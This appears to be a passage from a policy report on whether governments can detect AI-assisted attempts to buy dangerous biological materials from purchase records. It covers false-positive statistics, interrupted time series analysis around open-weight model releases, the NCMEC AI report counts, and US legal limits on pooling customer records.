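Jonas and Harper describe how Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records after the September 11 attacks for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists. His final list had 1,200 names, and five of them (0.4 percent) were hijackers, even though the hijackers' names were already known when he made it.

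The Intercept (2017) quoted an example of Sageman's in which police use a profile that is wrong 1 percent of the time to look for 22 terrorists among 25 million people, and arrest 250,000 innocent people. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the literature on prediction software and found practical and statistical problems. A 2008 report from the US National Research Council called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable", according to Tunkelang, in *NRC Report*.

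Critics of this view accept the arithmetic. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Taipale (2007) calculated that a 99.9 percent accurate system looking for 3,000 people among 300 million would flag 2,997 of them and 299,997 innocent people. He objected that nobody would build a system that acted on the result of a single pass through one database. Real systems work in stages, each passing on only the people it has flagged, so investigators use expensive checks and intrude on privacy only where an earlier stage has given them a reason.

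Data-mining specialist Ted Senator worked through an example in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009). He started with the same 3,000 targets and selected the riskiest 5 percent of the population, whose members were ten times as likely to be targets. He then applied two independent screening stages with 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy. If "ten times" is relative to the whole population, the risky group has 15 million people, including 1,500 targets. The first stage leaves about 150,000 innocent people and the second about 150, along with some 1,480 targets, so more than 90 percent of the people on the final list would be targets.

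But 1,500 targets were never in the risky group. To recover them, Taipale and Senator rely on link analysis, which means following a known person's contacts to others. Senator claims that the whole system would detect almost every group of reasonable size, but Dale isn't in a group. Taipale said in 2007 that attacks large enough to threaten national security generally still required some organisation, but part of the worry about AI advice is that one person might need fewer accomplices. The example also assumes that errors in the two stages are independent, which is hard to achieve with purchase records.

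The two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to follow leads from known suspects, and pointed out that the authorities already knew of two of the hijackers, one of whom was in the San Diego phone book under his own name. Senator agreed that searching for predictive patterns was unlikely to work as the first step of mass screening. He thought an alarm for carrying dangerous material could be a good first step, but that commercial transactions were often not a useful or appropriate source. An order for a sequence of concern resembles that alarm, while Dale's card statement is an ordinary commercial transaction.

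How many false positives people will tolerate depends on the consequences of each one. Schneier observes in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false alarm about card fraud leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. An alert inside a DNA company is nearly as minor, since staff email the student. A PPV of 0.8 percent might be acceptable there but intolerable if every report sent two FBI agents to her door.

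### What a quiet year shows

Now suppose a year goes by without a single recognised case of somebody using an open model's help to try to buy dangerous materials. If attempts did take place, the chance of such a year is

P(no recognised case) = exp(−λ·c·d·a)

where exp is the exponential function and

- λ (lambda) is the average number of attempts a year in which an open model helped;
- c is coverage, here the share of those attempts that leave a record someone checks;
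- d is the chance that the check leads to a report;
- a is the chance that investigators recognise both that AI helped and that the model was open.

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected number of recognised cases per year. If attempts are independent of one another, the formula then gives the chance of seeing none.

If c is 0.8, d is 0.5 and a is 0.1, investigators recognise only 4 percent of attempts. Ten attempts a year would then produce 0.4 recognised cases on average. The probability of a year with no recognised cases would be exp(−0.4), or 0.67, which is about two years in three.

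The formula also shows how many attempts a silent year can rule out. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the limit is the number that would produce silence only 5 percent of the time:

exp(−0.04 × λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 75

With these figures, a government that received no alerts for a year could rule out an average of more than about 75 attempts a year, but not a lower average. The next table changes one or two factors at a time.

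| Invented case | Attempts recognised | Chance of silence with ten attempts | Silent year rules out more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.8, d = 0.5, a = 0.1 | 4% | 67% | 75 a year |
| Complete coverage (c = 1) | 5% | 61% | 60 a year |
| Every check leads to a report (d = 1) | 8% | 45% | 37 a year |
| Both of these | 10% | 37% | 30 a year |
| Better recognition of open models (a = 0.5), c and d as at first | 20% | 14% | 15 a year |

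Doubling any factor has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them, but some factors have more room to improve. Coverage of 0.8 can rise by only a quarter, while recognition could rise tenfold. With perfect screening, every attempt would produce a report, but the chance of silence in this example would still be more than one in three if investigators recognised an open model only one time in ten. Better screening may stop more people, but a government would learn little about open models from it alone. Police would learn more by searching the laptops of the people it caught.

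Silence is stronger evidence if investigators examine every report and find no attempts of any kind, whether or not AI helped, because a then drops out of the formula. With the same c and d, ten attempts would go unnoticed only 2 percent of the time, and a silent year would rule out more than about seven attempts, including any in which an open model helped. But investigators would have to pick out a few real reports from the thousand false ones. If the false reports left them time to follow up only one report in ten, the chance of silence would go back to 67 percent.

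Silence should still lower estimates of misuse a little. Suppose officials think ten open-model attempts a year are as likely as none. In the original example, one silent year lowers the probability of ten from 50 percent to 40 percent, and five silent years lower it to 12 percent. But the models keep changing, so five silent years would mostly be evidence about what people did with old models, while the government would want to know about the latest one.

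The estimate gets weaker if the attempts are not independent. If one person places all ten orders with the same unchecked supplier, the checks have roughly one chance to work, instead of the ten they would have with ten strangers, and the chance of silence could approach 96 percent.

The public also sees less than the government does. IFP says there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. That is reassuring about finished weapons, but it leaves out failed orders, refused customers and secret investigations. Officials had similar trouble judging data-mining programmes. Harper (2007) said in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, his written answers to the committee that had heard Taipale, that secrecy made it difficult to know whether the programmes worked.

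### Gone away or gone elsewhere?

Screening can reduce alerts by deterrence, when people give up, or by displacement, when they try somewhere else. In the formula, deterrence lowers λ and displacement lowers c. If screening deters half of the ten attempts, the chance of a year without alerts rises from 67 to 82 percent. If it deters nobody, but half of the buyers who would have been checked move to suppliers that nobody watches, the chance also rises to 82 percent, although the danger hasn't changed.

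There is an older dispute of this kind about terrorism itself. Mueller and Stewart write in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* that Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since 2001, far fewer than drown in bathtubs. Others reply that the toll is low because of counter-terrorism measures. We can't tell from the number of deaths alone which side is right.

Research on car theft has separated deterring thieves from sending them to another target. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car, and thieves cannot see which cars have one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its introduction in American cities. They reasoned that hidden protection should deter thieves generally, while a visible lock may just send them to the next car. They found one fewer theft a year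 for every three transmitters installed in central cities. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after LoJack arrived, although other things may have contributed.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had the device because Ford put it into a publicly known set of new models in some states. Gonzalez-Navarro showed in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* that this left owners of unprotected cars worse off. A later version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that theft risk fell 48 percent for protected cars, and that thefts equal to 18 percent of the reduction moved to unprotected cars of the same models in other states. Most of the drop was therefore a real reduction in theft, even though the protection was public.

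DNA screening resembles both cases. Customers can't see whether a company that says nothing about screening is checking their orders, as in Boston. But buyers can look up which countries have a screening law, and they will be able to check the list of approved suppliers to be published under NSTM-6, which is closer to Mexico.

Senator argues that blocking a known method forces attackers to spend time and money on a new one, which they may get wrong the first time. More complicated plans also involve more people outside the plot, any of whom might notice something. Taipale adds that avoidance can be a warning sign. British forces in Northern Ireland used to watch the side roads near a roadblock to see who turned off. For a DNA company, the equivalent would be a customer who drops an order as soon as staff ask about it. Plenty of innocent customers also drop orders, because the price is too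 high or the delay too long, so this sign has a base-rate problem. It would be more useful if companies could see that the same person had dropped several orders.

### Is 80 percent coverage enough?

IFP's guide makes the strongest case that partial screening works. It argues that one company without checks doesn't undo the others' efforts, because screening helps in three ways: denial (refusing an order), deterrence, and monitoring (alerting the police to buyers who place suspicious orders). Its main example is LoJack car trackers, since theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had them. IFP concludes that screening at 70 to 80 percent coverage would meaningfully reduce the risk, as long as the screening works and buyers can't tell which companies do it.

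A footnote calls the 80 percent figure "more of a target than a threshold" and says that 75 percent would already be much better than 30. The model behind the figure is unpublished but available on request.

A simplified version of the model shows how much its results depend on the chosen probabilities. In the earlier example, where buyers pick companies at random and 80 percent of companies screen, an order for a dangerous sequence had a 72 percent chance of triggering an alert. If companies refused every order that triggered an alert and every refused buyer tried again, 63 percent of buyers would succeed within three orders. If half of the refused buyers gave up or were stopped by the police after each refusal, 44 percent would ever succeed. With the same dropout rate but only 20 percent of companies screening, 90 percent would. Most of the protection in this example depends on what happens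 after a refusal. A company that refuses Dale's order and tells nobody blocks that order but gives the authorities no alert to count.

The car analogy has two weaknesses. Ayres and Levitt could measure deterrence because cities had many thefts before LoJack arrived. Nobody has a comparable count of malicious DNA orders, so if screening cut them from four a year to one, the public record might not change. Car thieves also steal repeatedly, which gives police many chances to catch them with a hidden transmitter, whereas somebody planning a biological attack might need to succeed only once.

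IFP's 80 percent target counts companies, and by that measure IFP considers screening far from adequate. Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, which would mean 80 percent of orders are already screened. Neither figure gives the share of malicious orders that are screened, which is the input to the silence formula and could be much lower.

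IFP's strategy makes this share harder to measure in public because it depends on buyers not knowing which companies screen. That is one reason three studies that tested companies' screening remain unpublished. The guide's authors worked on one of them with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium and have reviewed evidence from the other two. Officials could see such results in confidence and put their own estimates of c and d into the formula, but outsiders would have to trust the government's interpretation of a year without alerts.

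## Would more reports after a model release show that the model caused them?

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model in March, and DNA companies send the FBI more reports over the next twelve months than in the twelve months before. The increase alone wouldn't show that the model caused it. Public health researchers often judge similar claims, usually with a method called an interrupted time series.

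### The Italian smoking ban

Researchers count something at regular intervals before and after a change. They extend the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the change. The gap between that projection and the later counts is the estimated effect.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They had 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. After the ban, admissions ran about 11 percent below the line. In its simplest form the model is

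expected count = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × time since the change

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and "time since the change" stays at 0 until it happens. β0 is the starting level, β1 the trend that already existed, β2 the sudden jump and β3 any change in the slope. (For counts, researchers usually fit this to the logarithm of the expected count.)

The method needs a stable way of counting, a clear date for the change, and preferably a comparison group that the change did not affect. Italy more or less had the first two, but a new blood test for heart attacks had been spreading since 2000 and could have changed how many cases doctors recorded.

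A comparison group helps with problems like that. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* used Scotland as the comparison for a health reform that applied only to England. Researchers can also withdraw the change and see whether the effect reverses. This is possible in principle with a hosted model, which its developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw published weights.

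### How large a rise could a government detect?

Even if the long-run average is well established at 50 company reports a year, the yearly count will still vary by chance. If the reports are independent of one another, the square root of the yearly count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average.

Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and they want 80 percent power, meaning that the test would notice a real change four times in five. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, these choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. So

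√(new average) = √50 + ½ × (1.645 + 0.842) ≈ 8.31

and the new average is about 69. The true rate has to rise by 38 percent before the test will reliably notice.

If the government has only one earlier year to compare with, that year's count is uncertain too. The margin grows by a factor of √2, and the rate has to reach about 78. The same arithmetic, which is rough for very small counts, gives these figures:

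| Reports a year before the release | Rate needed if the baseline is known | Rate needed if it comes from a single year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 (up 140%) | 16 (up 220%) |
| 50 | 69 (up 38%) | 78 (up 56%) |
| 500 | 557 (up 11%) | 582 (up 16%) |

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) describes a simple way to compare two observed counts. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each report is equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. Suppose there were 50 reports in the first year and 65 in the second. A fair coin tossed 115 times comes up heads at least 65 times in about 10 percent of tries, so the rise isn't significant at the 5 percent level. If the underlying rate were known to be 50 a year, a count of 65 or more would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, and the same rise would be significant.

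Real counts usually vary more than this (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2019, *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*). Reports tend to arrive in clumps because one cautious compliance department or persistent buyer can produce a dozen. If the variance were three times the average, the rate would have to rise from 50 to about 85, even with a known baseline.

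False positives make real changes even harder to detect. In the earlier example of a million DNA orders, 8 of the 1,008 reports were real. A test on the raw count would need about 80 extra reports to detect an increase. Since companies reported 80 percent of malicious orders, those orders would have to rise from 10 to about 110. A government could avoid this problem by counting only confirmed cases, but its count of 8 would still have to double.

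Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025) note in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* that few published studies of this kind discuss their statistical power, and that a non-significant result from a study with low power doesn't show that there was no effect. Finding no significant rise in 50 reports would therefore not show that the model had no effect.

### Which release?

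Unlike a smoking ban, which starts on one day, open-weight models are released repeatedly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists at least six open-weight releases between 1 December 2025 and 20 April 2026, from DeepSeek, Z.AI, Moonshot and Google. That is more than one a month, so a year of reports after any one release also covers many others. If an analyst tested all six dates separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 26 percent.

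A shorter window would contain fewer releases, but also fewer reports. At 50 reports a year, about 17 would arrive in four months, and that number would have to rise to about 28 for the test to have the same power. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, also found that shorter series need larger effects.

It is also unclear when the effect should appear. Dale might order something the week he downloads the model or spend a year planning first. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance whether they expect a sudden or gradual change, and after what delay. An analyst who chooses the delay after seeing the data is likely to find one that fits.

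Closed models also make it harder to attribute an increase in reports to an open model, because similarly capable closed models may already have been available for months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. When the open model had to have the higher score, the gap was six months. Epoch AI says both figures may understate the true gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

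Suppose a closed model gains the ability to give a certain kind of help in January, and an open model gains it in May. If reports rise that summer, some of the buyers in them may have been using the closed model since January. An analyst could look for two jumps, but with 17 reports every four months, both would be hard to see.

The lag seems a little longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven. Neither general ability nor hacking skill directly measures how well a model could coach somebody in biology, so the lag that matters for DNA orders could be different.

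No country can play Scotland's part here either, because people nearly everywhere can download the weights on the day they come out.

### The flood of AI reports at NCMEC

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual abuse online. US companies must report abuse material when they become aware of it on their services. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, an increase large enough to see without statistical analysis.

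In July 2025, the *New York Times* published the figure for the first half of the year, 485,000 reports, under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. A day later, it added a correction that the number also included attempts to make such images (Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*). But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and the public did not know what they were about.

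Bloomberg published the explanation in January 2026, in a story The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had been scanning data it had gathered to train its own models, much of it from the public web, for matches with known images of abuse. A spokesperson said none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had chosen a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives.

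NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the year's 1.5 million AI-related reports to Amazon AI Services, and adds that they included no actionable information about offenders or victims. Amazon puts the number at 1,098,047. In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that after a staff review it had confirmed 4,376 of these reports and retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 percent, as false positives. So nearly three quarters of the year's AI-related reports came from one company scanning a new kind of data with a loose filter.

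The misunderstanding was easy to make because the form that companies fill in had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". A company might tick it because an image was AI-generated, because a user had asked a chatbot for one, or because the company had found an old photograph in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that these reports look identical unless the company adds a note.

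She also concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material, which now seems too strong. She relied partly on an NCMEC official's remark that AI-related reports from everyone but Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", though the official may have meant only reports about training data. NCMEC has since counted more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make such material with AI. About 145,000 of these involved users who gave an AI tool an abuse file without a text prompt, so it is mostly unclear what they wanted from it. Another 133,000 reports contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI. NCMEC's page doesn't break down the 2024 total this way, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the rise was real.

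The checkbox also misses many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, while reporting companies labelled just over 11,000. None of these totals separates open models from hosted ones.

### More reports without more crime

A rise in reports can have several causes, and some of them leave recognisable signs.

| Possible cause | Example | Sign to look for |
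|---|---|---|
| A new duty to report | A 2024 US law made companies report child sex trafficking, and such reports rose 323 percent in 2025 | Many companies start reporting more at about the same time |
| A new source or a looser filter | Amazon's scans | One company accounts for most of the rise, and the share of reports that prove real falls |
| A new label | FinCEN's key term for deepfake fraud | Labelled reports rise while the total hardly changes |
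| More innocent customers | Growing sales of synthetic DNA | Reports per order stay the same |
| More real attempts | More people like Dale | Confirmed cases rise too |

A model release can coincide with other changes that affect the number of reports. For example, reports to the FBI could rise sharply during 2027 even if AI use doesn't change, because NSTM-6's direct reporting of flagged DNA orders takes effect. Any before-and-after comparison for a model released that year will span this change in how reports are counted, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that such changes can bias the result.

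### Ways to count better

The simplest improvement would be a field for AI use with a definition that stays the same for years. Pfefferkorn has asked NCMEC for a more detailed form. NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system, but that reports can only be as good as the information companies choose to supply.

Suppliers rarely know whether AI helped, so for chokepoint records, police could fill in the AI-use field when they close a case. The form should separate "nobody looked for AI use" from "we looked and found none". Otherwise, AI use would appear to rise when police started searching laptops more often. The form should also have separate boxes for hosted models, open models and models that police couldn't identify. If officials later changed the definition of AI use, they could record cases under both versions for a year to see how much difference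 the change made.

Another option is to audit a random sample of reports. If someone had checked 100 of Amazon's reports at random, there would have been about a 67 percent chance that none were real. That result would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 3 percent of the whole batch were real, and it might have prevented six months of misleading headlines.

An audit can also make old and new reports comparable. Reviewers would judge a sample from before the release and one from after it by the same standard, without seeing the dates. This works less well when real cases are very rare. If 0.8 percent of reports are real, a sample of 100 will usually contain at most one real case, so the reviewers would have to read nearly all the reports. The files must still exist, and European sellers of explosives precursors have to keep theirs for only 18 months. Reviewers also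 can't recover a chat history that nobody collected at the time.

The third design has no equivalent of Scotland to compare against, so it compares two kinds of purchase instead. AI advice should matter most for goods that take knowledge to misuse, such as synthetic DNA, and least for goods that need no instructions, such as ready-made ammunition. A new law or publicity campaign that makes everyone report more should raise reports about both kinds, whereas a model should raise reports about the first kind more. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compares four ways of building a comparison group into the analysis. One is to subtract one series from the other and look for a break in the difference.

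Suppose reports about the first kind of goods rise from 50 to 80 and reports about the second from 50 to 65. Judging by the second kind, reports about the first might have risen to 65 without the model, so the model might account for the other 15. But all four counts vary by chance, and a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the model had no effect. If the second count stayed at 50, the first would have to rise to more than 90 for the comparison to have the usual 80 percent power.

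The two kinds of goods would also need similar reporting rules, which American DNA suppliers and ammunition sellers don't have. Two groups of chemicals would be a closer match. An EU country could compare reports about two groups of explosives precursors, one easier to misuse without expert help than the other, since the same shops would report both under the same 24-hour rule. Specialists would have to sort the chemicals before anyone looked at the counts, and the authorities would have good reason not to publish the list.

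## What laws limit pooling these records?

An FBI official who wanted to find someone like Dale before anyone had named him might propose a single database of every DNA order, chemical sale, GPU rental and card payment in the country, which analysts could search for worrying combinations. The law treats the steps toward such a database very differently. Dale's DNA company might keep a record of his order, report him because something about the order worried its staff, hand over his file because the police demanded it, or hand over the files of all its customers, including the doctoral student, whom nobody suspects.

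Governments in Europe and North America already require some companies to keep records and report suspicious activity. The strongest legal objections are to handing over records in bulk, which a pooled database would need.

### What people lose by telling a company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to carry one out. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people generally lose this protection for information they give to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating Miller over untaxed whiskey had used subpoenas to get his cheques and deposit slips from two banks. A subpoena is a written demand for evidence that, unlike a warrant, doesn't require a judge to find probable cause first. The Court held that Miller had taken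 the risk that his banks would pass on what he had shown them. It reasoned similarly in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) about the numbers a robbery suspect had dialled, which the phone company recorded at the police's request.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court had already upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements that banks keep copies of customers' records and report large cash transactions. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that in a sense "a person is defined by the checks he writes". Justice Powell voted to uphold the rules but warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions. Requiring reports of every card payment in the country would be such an extension.

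Under these rulings, the FBI could subpoena Dale's file from the DNA company or the chemical supplier. Often it wouldn't need a subpoena, because no general federal privacy law stops such companies from volunteering a customer's file, although their own contracts and privacy policies might.

### Location data and the *Chatrie* ruling

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a suspect's location records from his phone company, even though the company owned them. The records traced nearly all his movements, and the company kept them for every customer, so police could see the past movements of someone they had only just begun to suspect.

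In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to look for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. After two rounds of narrowing, Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that acquiring his location data was a search, even though the data covered only a short period. It left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

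This case is the closest the Court has come to the FBI's problem, because the police started with a place and a time but no name. Chatrie's lawyers warned that the government could use such searches to learn who was at a church, a political rally or a gun shop (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). The same objection could apply to a search for everyone who bought a certain reagent in March. Justice Alito, dissenting, complained that the ruling would unsettle the law without affecting the outcome of the case.

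*Chatrie* probably doesn't protect most purchase records. The Court contrasted location data with bank records and dialled numbers, so *Miller* seems to stand. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) draw a two-part test for protection from the decision. The data must be highly sensitive, and the customer must not have shared them so that the company could see or use them.

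On that test, Dale's DNA order looks unprotected, because he sent the company his sequence so that it would read the sequence and make the DNA. His chemical order and cloud bill look unprotected for similar reasons. The files on his rented GPUs are different, because he wanted the provider to store and process them without looking at them. The Court compared location data with emails and documents that people keep on Google's servers. Prompts to a hosted model are harder to classify, because the customer wants a reply from the software but doesn't expect the provider's staff to read the prompts.

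Lawyers could also argue that pooling changes the character of ordinary records. A gene order, a reagent purchase, a GPU rental and a year of card payments together reveal far more about the student than any one of them does. The judges in *Carpenter* worried about records that cover everyone and reach back in time, and the FBI's database would do both. The government could answer that combining unprotected records doesn't make them protected. The Supreme Court has not decided this question for purchase records.

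### Demands for everything

Companies have rights in their records too. Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because a hotel that refused could be punished before it had a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. The ruling left the record-keeping requirement in place. The Court allows looser inspection of closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. A government might argue that DNA synthesis should be the fifth.

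*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) involved something closer to a bulk handover of records. New York had passed a law requiring home-sharing sites to send it monthly data on their local listings and hosts, to help it catch illegal rentals. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding it probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights. The judge reasoned that the city couldn't demand records on a whole industry's customers merely because some of those records would be useful. The city later agreed to a narrower version of the law.

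The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a law that made all DNA companies send the FBI their full order books every month would invite the same challenge. A law that made them report only flagged orders would be more likely to survive, because it would resemble the duty in *Shultz*, which covered transactions with a suspicious feature rather than whole accounts.

Federal courts have also resisted reading older laws as permission for bulk collection. After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency used a law about records "relevant" to an investigation to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), an appeals court held that the law didn't authorize this. The government had argued that it needed the whole collection to find the few relevant calls, which is also the best argument for pooling purchase records.

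Companies may also use *Chatrie* to resist broad demands. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* says the decision gives individuals and businesses stronger grounds to challenge requests for many kinds of digital records. That is a defence lawyer's reading of a ruling about location data, and Fritze describes the decision as relatively limited. But a company that expects to win in court may be more likely to challenge a demand for its customer list.

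### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that searches its own customers' files doesn't violate it unless the company is acting as the government's agent. To decide whether it was, courts usually ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised one image attached to a customer's email as known child abuse material. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, the non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, where an analyst opened it and looked at three other attachments. The appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or its agent, and that opening the email went beyond what AOL had done. Police can generally repeat a search a company has already made, but going further may require a warrant.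 Ackerman still lost his case because the courts found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

A company can also become a government agent when a regulation pushes it to search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, partly because federal rules encouraged the tests and gave the government access to the results.

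Mandatory DNA screening could be challenged on the same reasoning, but it would probably survive, because customers give the company the sequence to read and because courts allow some routine safety inspections without warrants. A law ordering cloud providers to scan the files on rented machines would be much more vulnerable. If a court found that each scan was a warrantless government search, prosecutors could lose the evidence against Dale that the law was meant to produce. Congress avoided this problem by requiring online services to report child abuse material they find while stating that they don't have to look for it.

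### Cloud files and the emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which should include most GPU rental. It sets three levels of protection:

- A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as the customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment.
- Other records about the customer, such as detailed usage logs, need a court order based on specific facts showing that they matter to an investigation.
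- The content of the customer's files needs a warrant in practice.

The Act also restricts what a provider can volunteer. A DNA company worried about a customer can usually call the FBI and describe everything, but a cloud provider generally can't volunteer even Dale's billing record to the government unless an exception applies. One exception covers emergencies, when the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the government needs the information without delay. Another covers disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property, for example against customers who pay with stolen cards.

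The emergency exception suits a case where a customer has written that he will kill somebody tonight. It fits Dale's rental badly, because heavy use of eight GPUs doesn't suggest that anybody is in danger. These limits help explain why the Cloud Security Act's sponsors wanted to allow voluntary reports.

The Act does not stop a provider from giving billing records to another private company. Brokers have sold federal agencies personal data that the agencies would need a court order to demand from the original source. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to end such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Privacy groups say the practice gets around the Constitution. Defenders say it makes little sense to bar the police from buying data that advertisers and foreign governments can buy.

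### Bank records and secret reports

Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978 to limit the effect of *Miller*. The Act normally requires a federal agency to have a subpoena, a warrant, a formal written request or the customer's consent to get a person's bank records. The agency must often notify the customer, who can then ask a court to block the request. It can delay the notice if giving it would endanger an investigation, and grand jury subpoenas, which federal prosecutors use routinely, are mostly exempt from the notice requirement. The Act doesn't apply to state and local police.

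Federal law allows banks to file suspicious activity reports and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A bank may not reveal a report, or even that one exists, to anyone except a short list of recipients, including FinCEN, the police and bank regulators. Disclosing a report to anyone else can be a crime. In 2021 a former FinCEN official, Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, was sentenced to six months in prison for giving reports to a journalist.

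The secrecy keeps suspects from destroying evidence and protects innocent people from suspicions they can't answer. It also means that Dale's bank could never tell the DNA company that it had reported him. A different law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, restricts what banks tell outside companies about their customers, and it would apply to a reviewer who wanted to check whether the student received a university salary. The simplest solution would be for the student to consent, but Dale could refuse.

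Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gives banks two ways to share information. FinCEN can send them the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and each bank then searches its own files and reports any match. Banks that have registered with FinCEN can also share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. The first method lets investigators search many banks' records without pooling them, but only for names they already have. DNA companies, chemical suppliers and cloud providers can't use either method because the law covers only financial institutions.

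### Once an agency has the records

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs the files that federal agencies keep about people and look up by name or another identifier. An agency must publish a notice describing each such collection, and it can't pass a person's record to another agency without consent unless an exception applies. The broadest exception is for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write these routine uses themselves, which loosens the limit. The Act covers only American citizens and permanent residents, so Khalid Aldawsari, the Saudi student caught after a chemical supplier's tip, would not have been protected.

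Congress added rules on matching databases in 1988. They require a written agreement between the agencies and an independent check of a match before the government acts against anyone. The rules were written mainly for comparisons that check welfare benefits or federal payrolls, so they would mostly not cover a database built to look for attackers. Such safeguards would be well suited to a search that produces a thousand false reports for every eight true ones.

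Civil-liberties groups worry most about reuse at this stage. A database of reagent buyers could interest immigration officers, tax inspectors or a prosecutor looking for women who bought abortion pills. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, which makes this worry plausible. Security officials can reply that a statute could limit the database to a few serious crimes and punish misuse. Congress went further with guns in 1986, when it barred the government from setting up a national registry of gun owners.

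### Rivals comparing customers

A clearinghouse run by the DNA companies themselves would avoid many of these limits, because the Privacy Act and the Fourth Amendment don't apply to private companies acting on their own. But the companies would have to protect their customers' trade secrets. A sequence can be the most valuable thing a biotech customer owns, and the customer's contract usually requires confidentiality. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to the government solely to report a suspected crime, but it gives no similar protection for showing the secret to a competitor. Some screening systems reduce the problem with cryptography. SecureDNA, for example, compares sequences in a scrambled form, so the people running the database never see the order.

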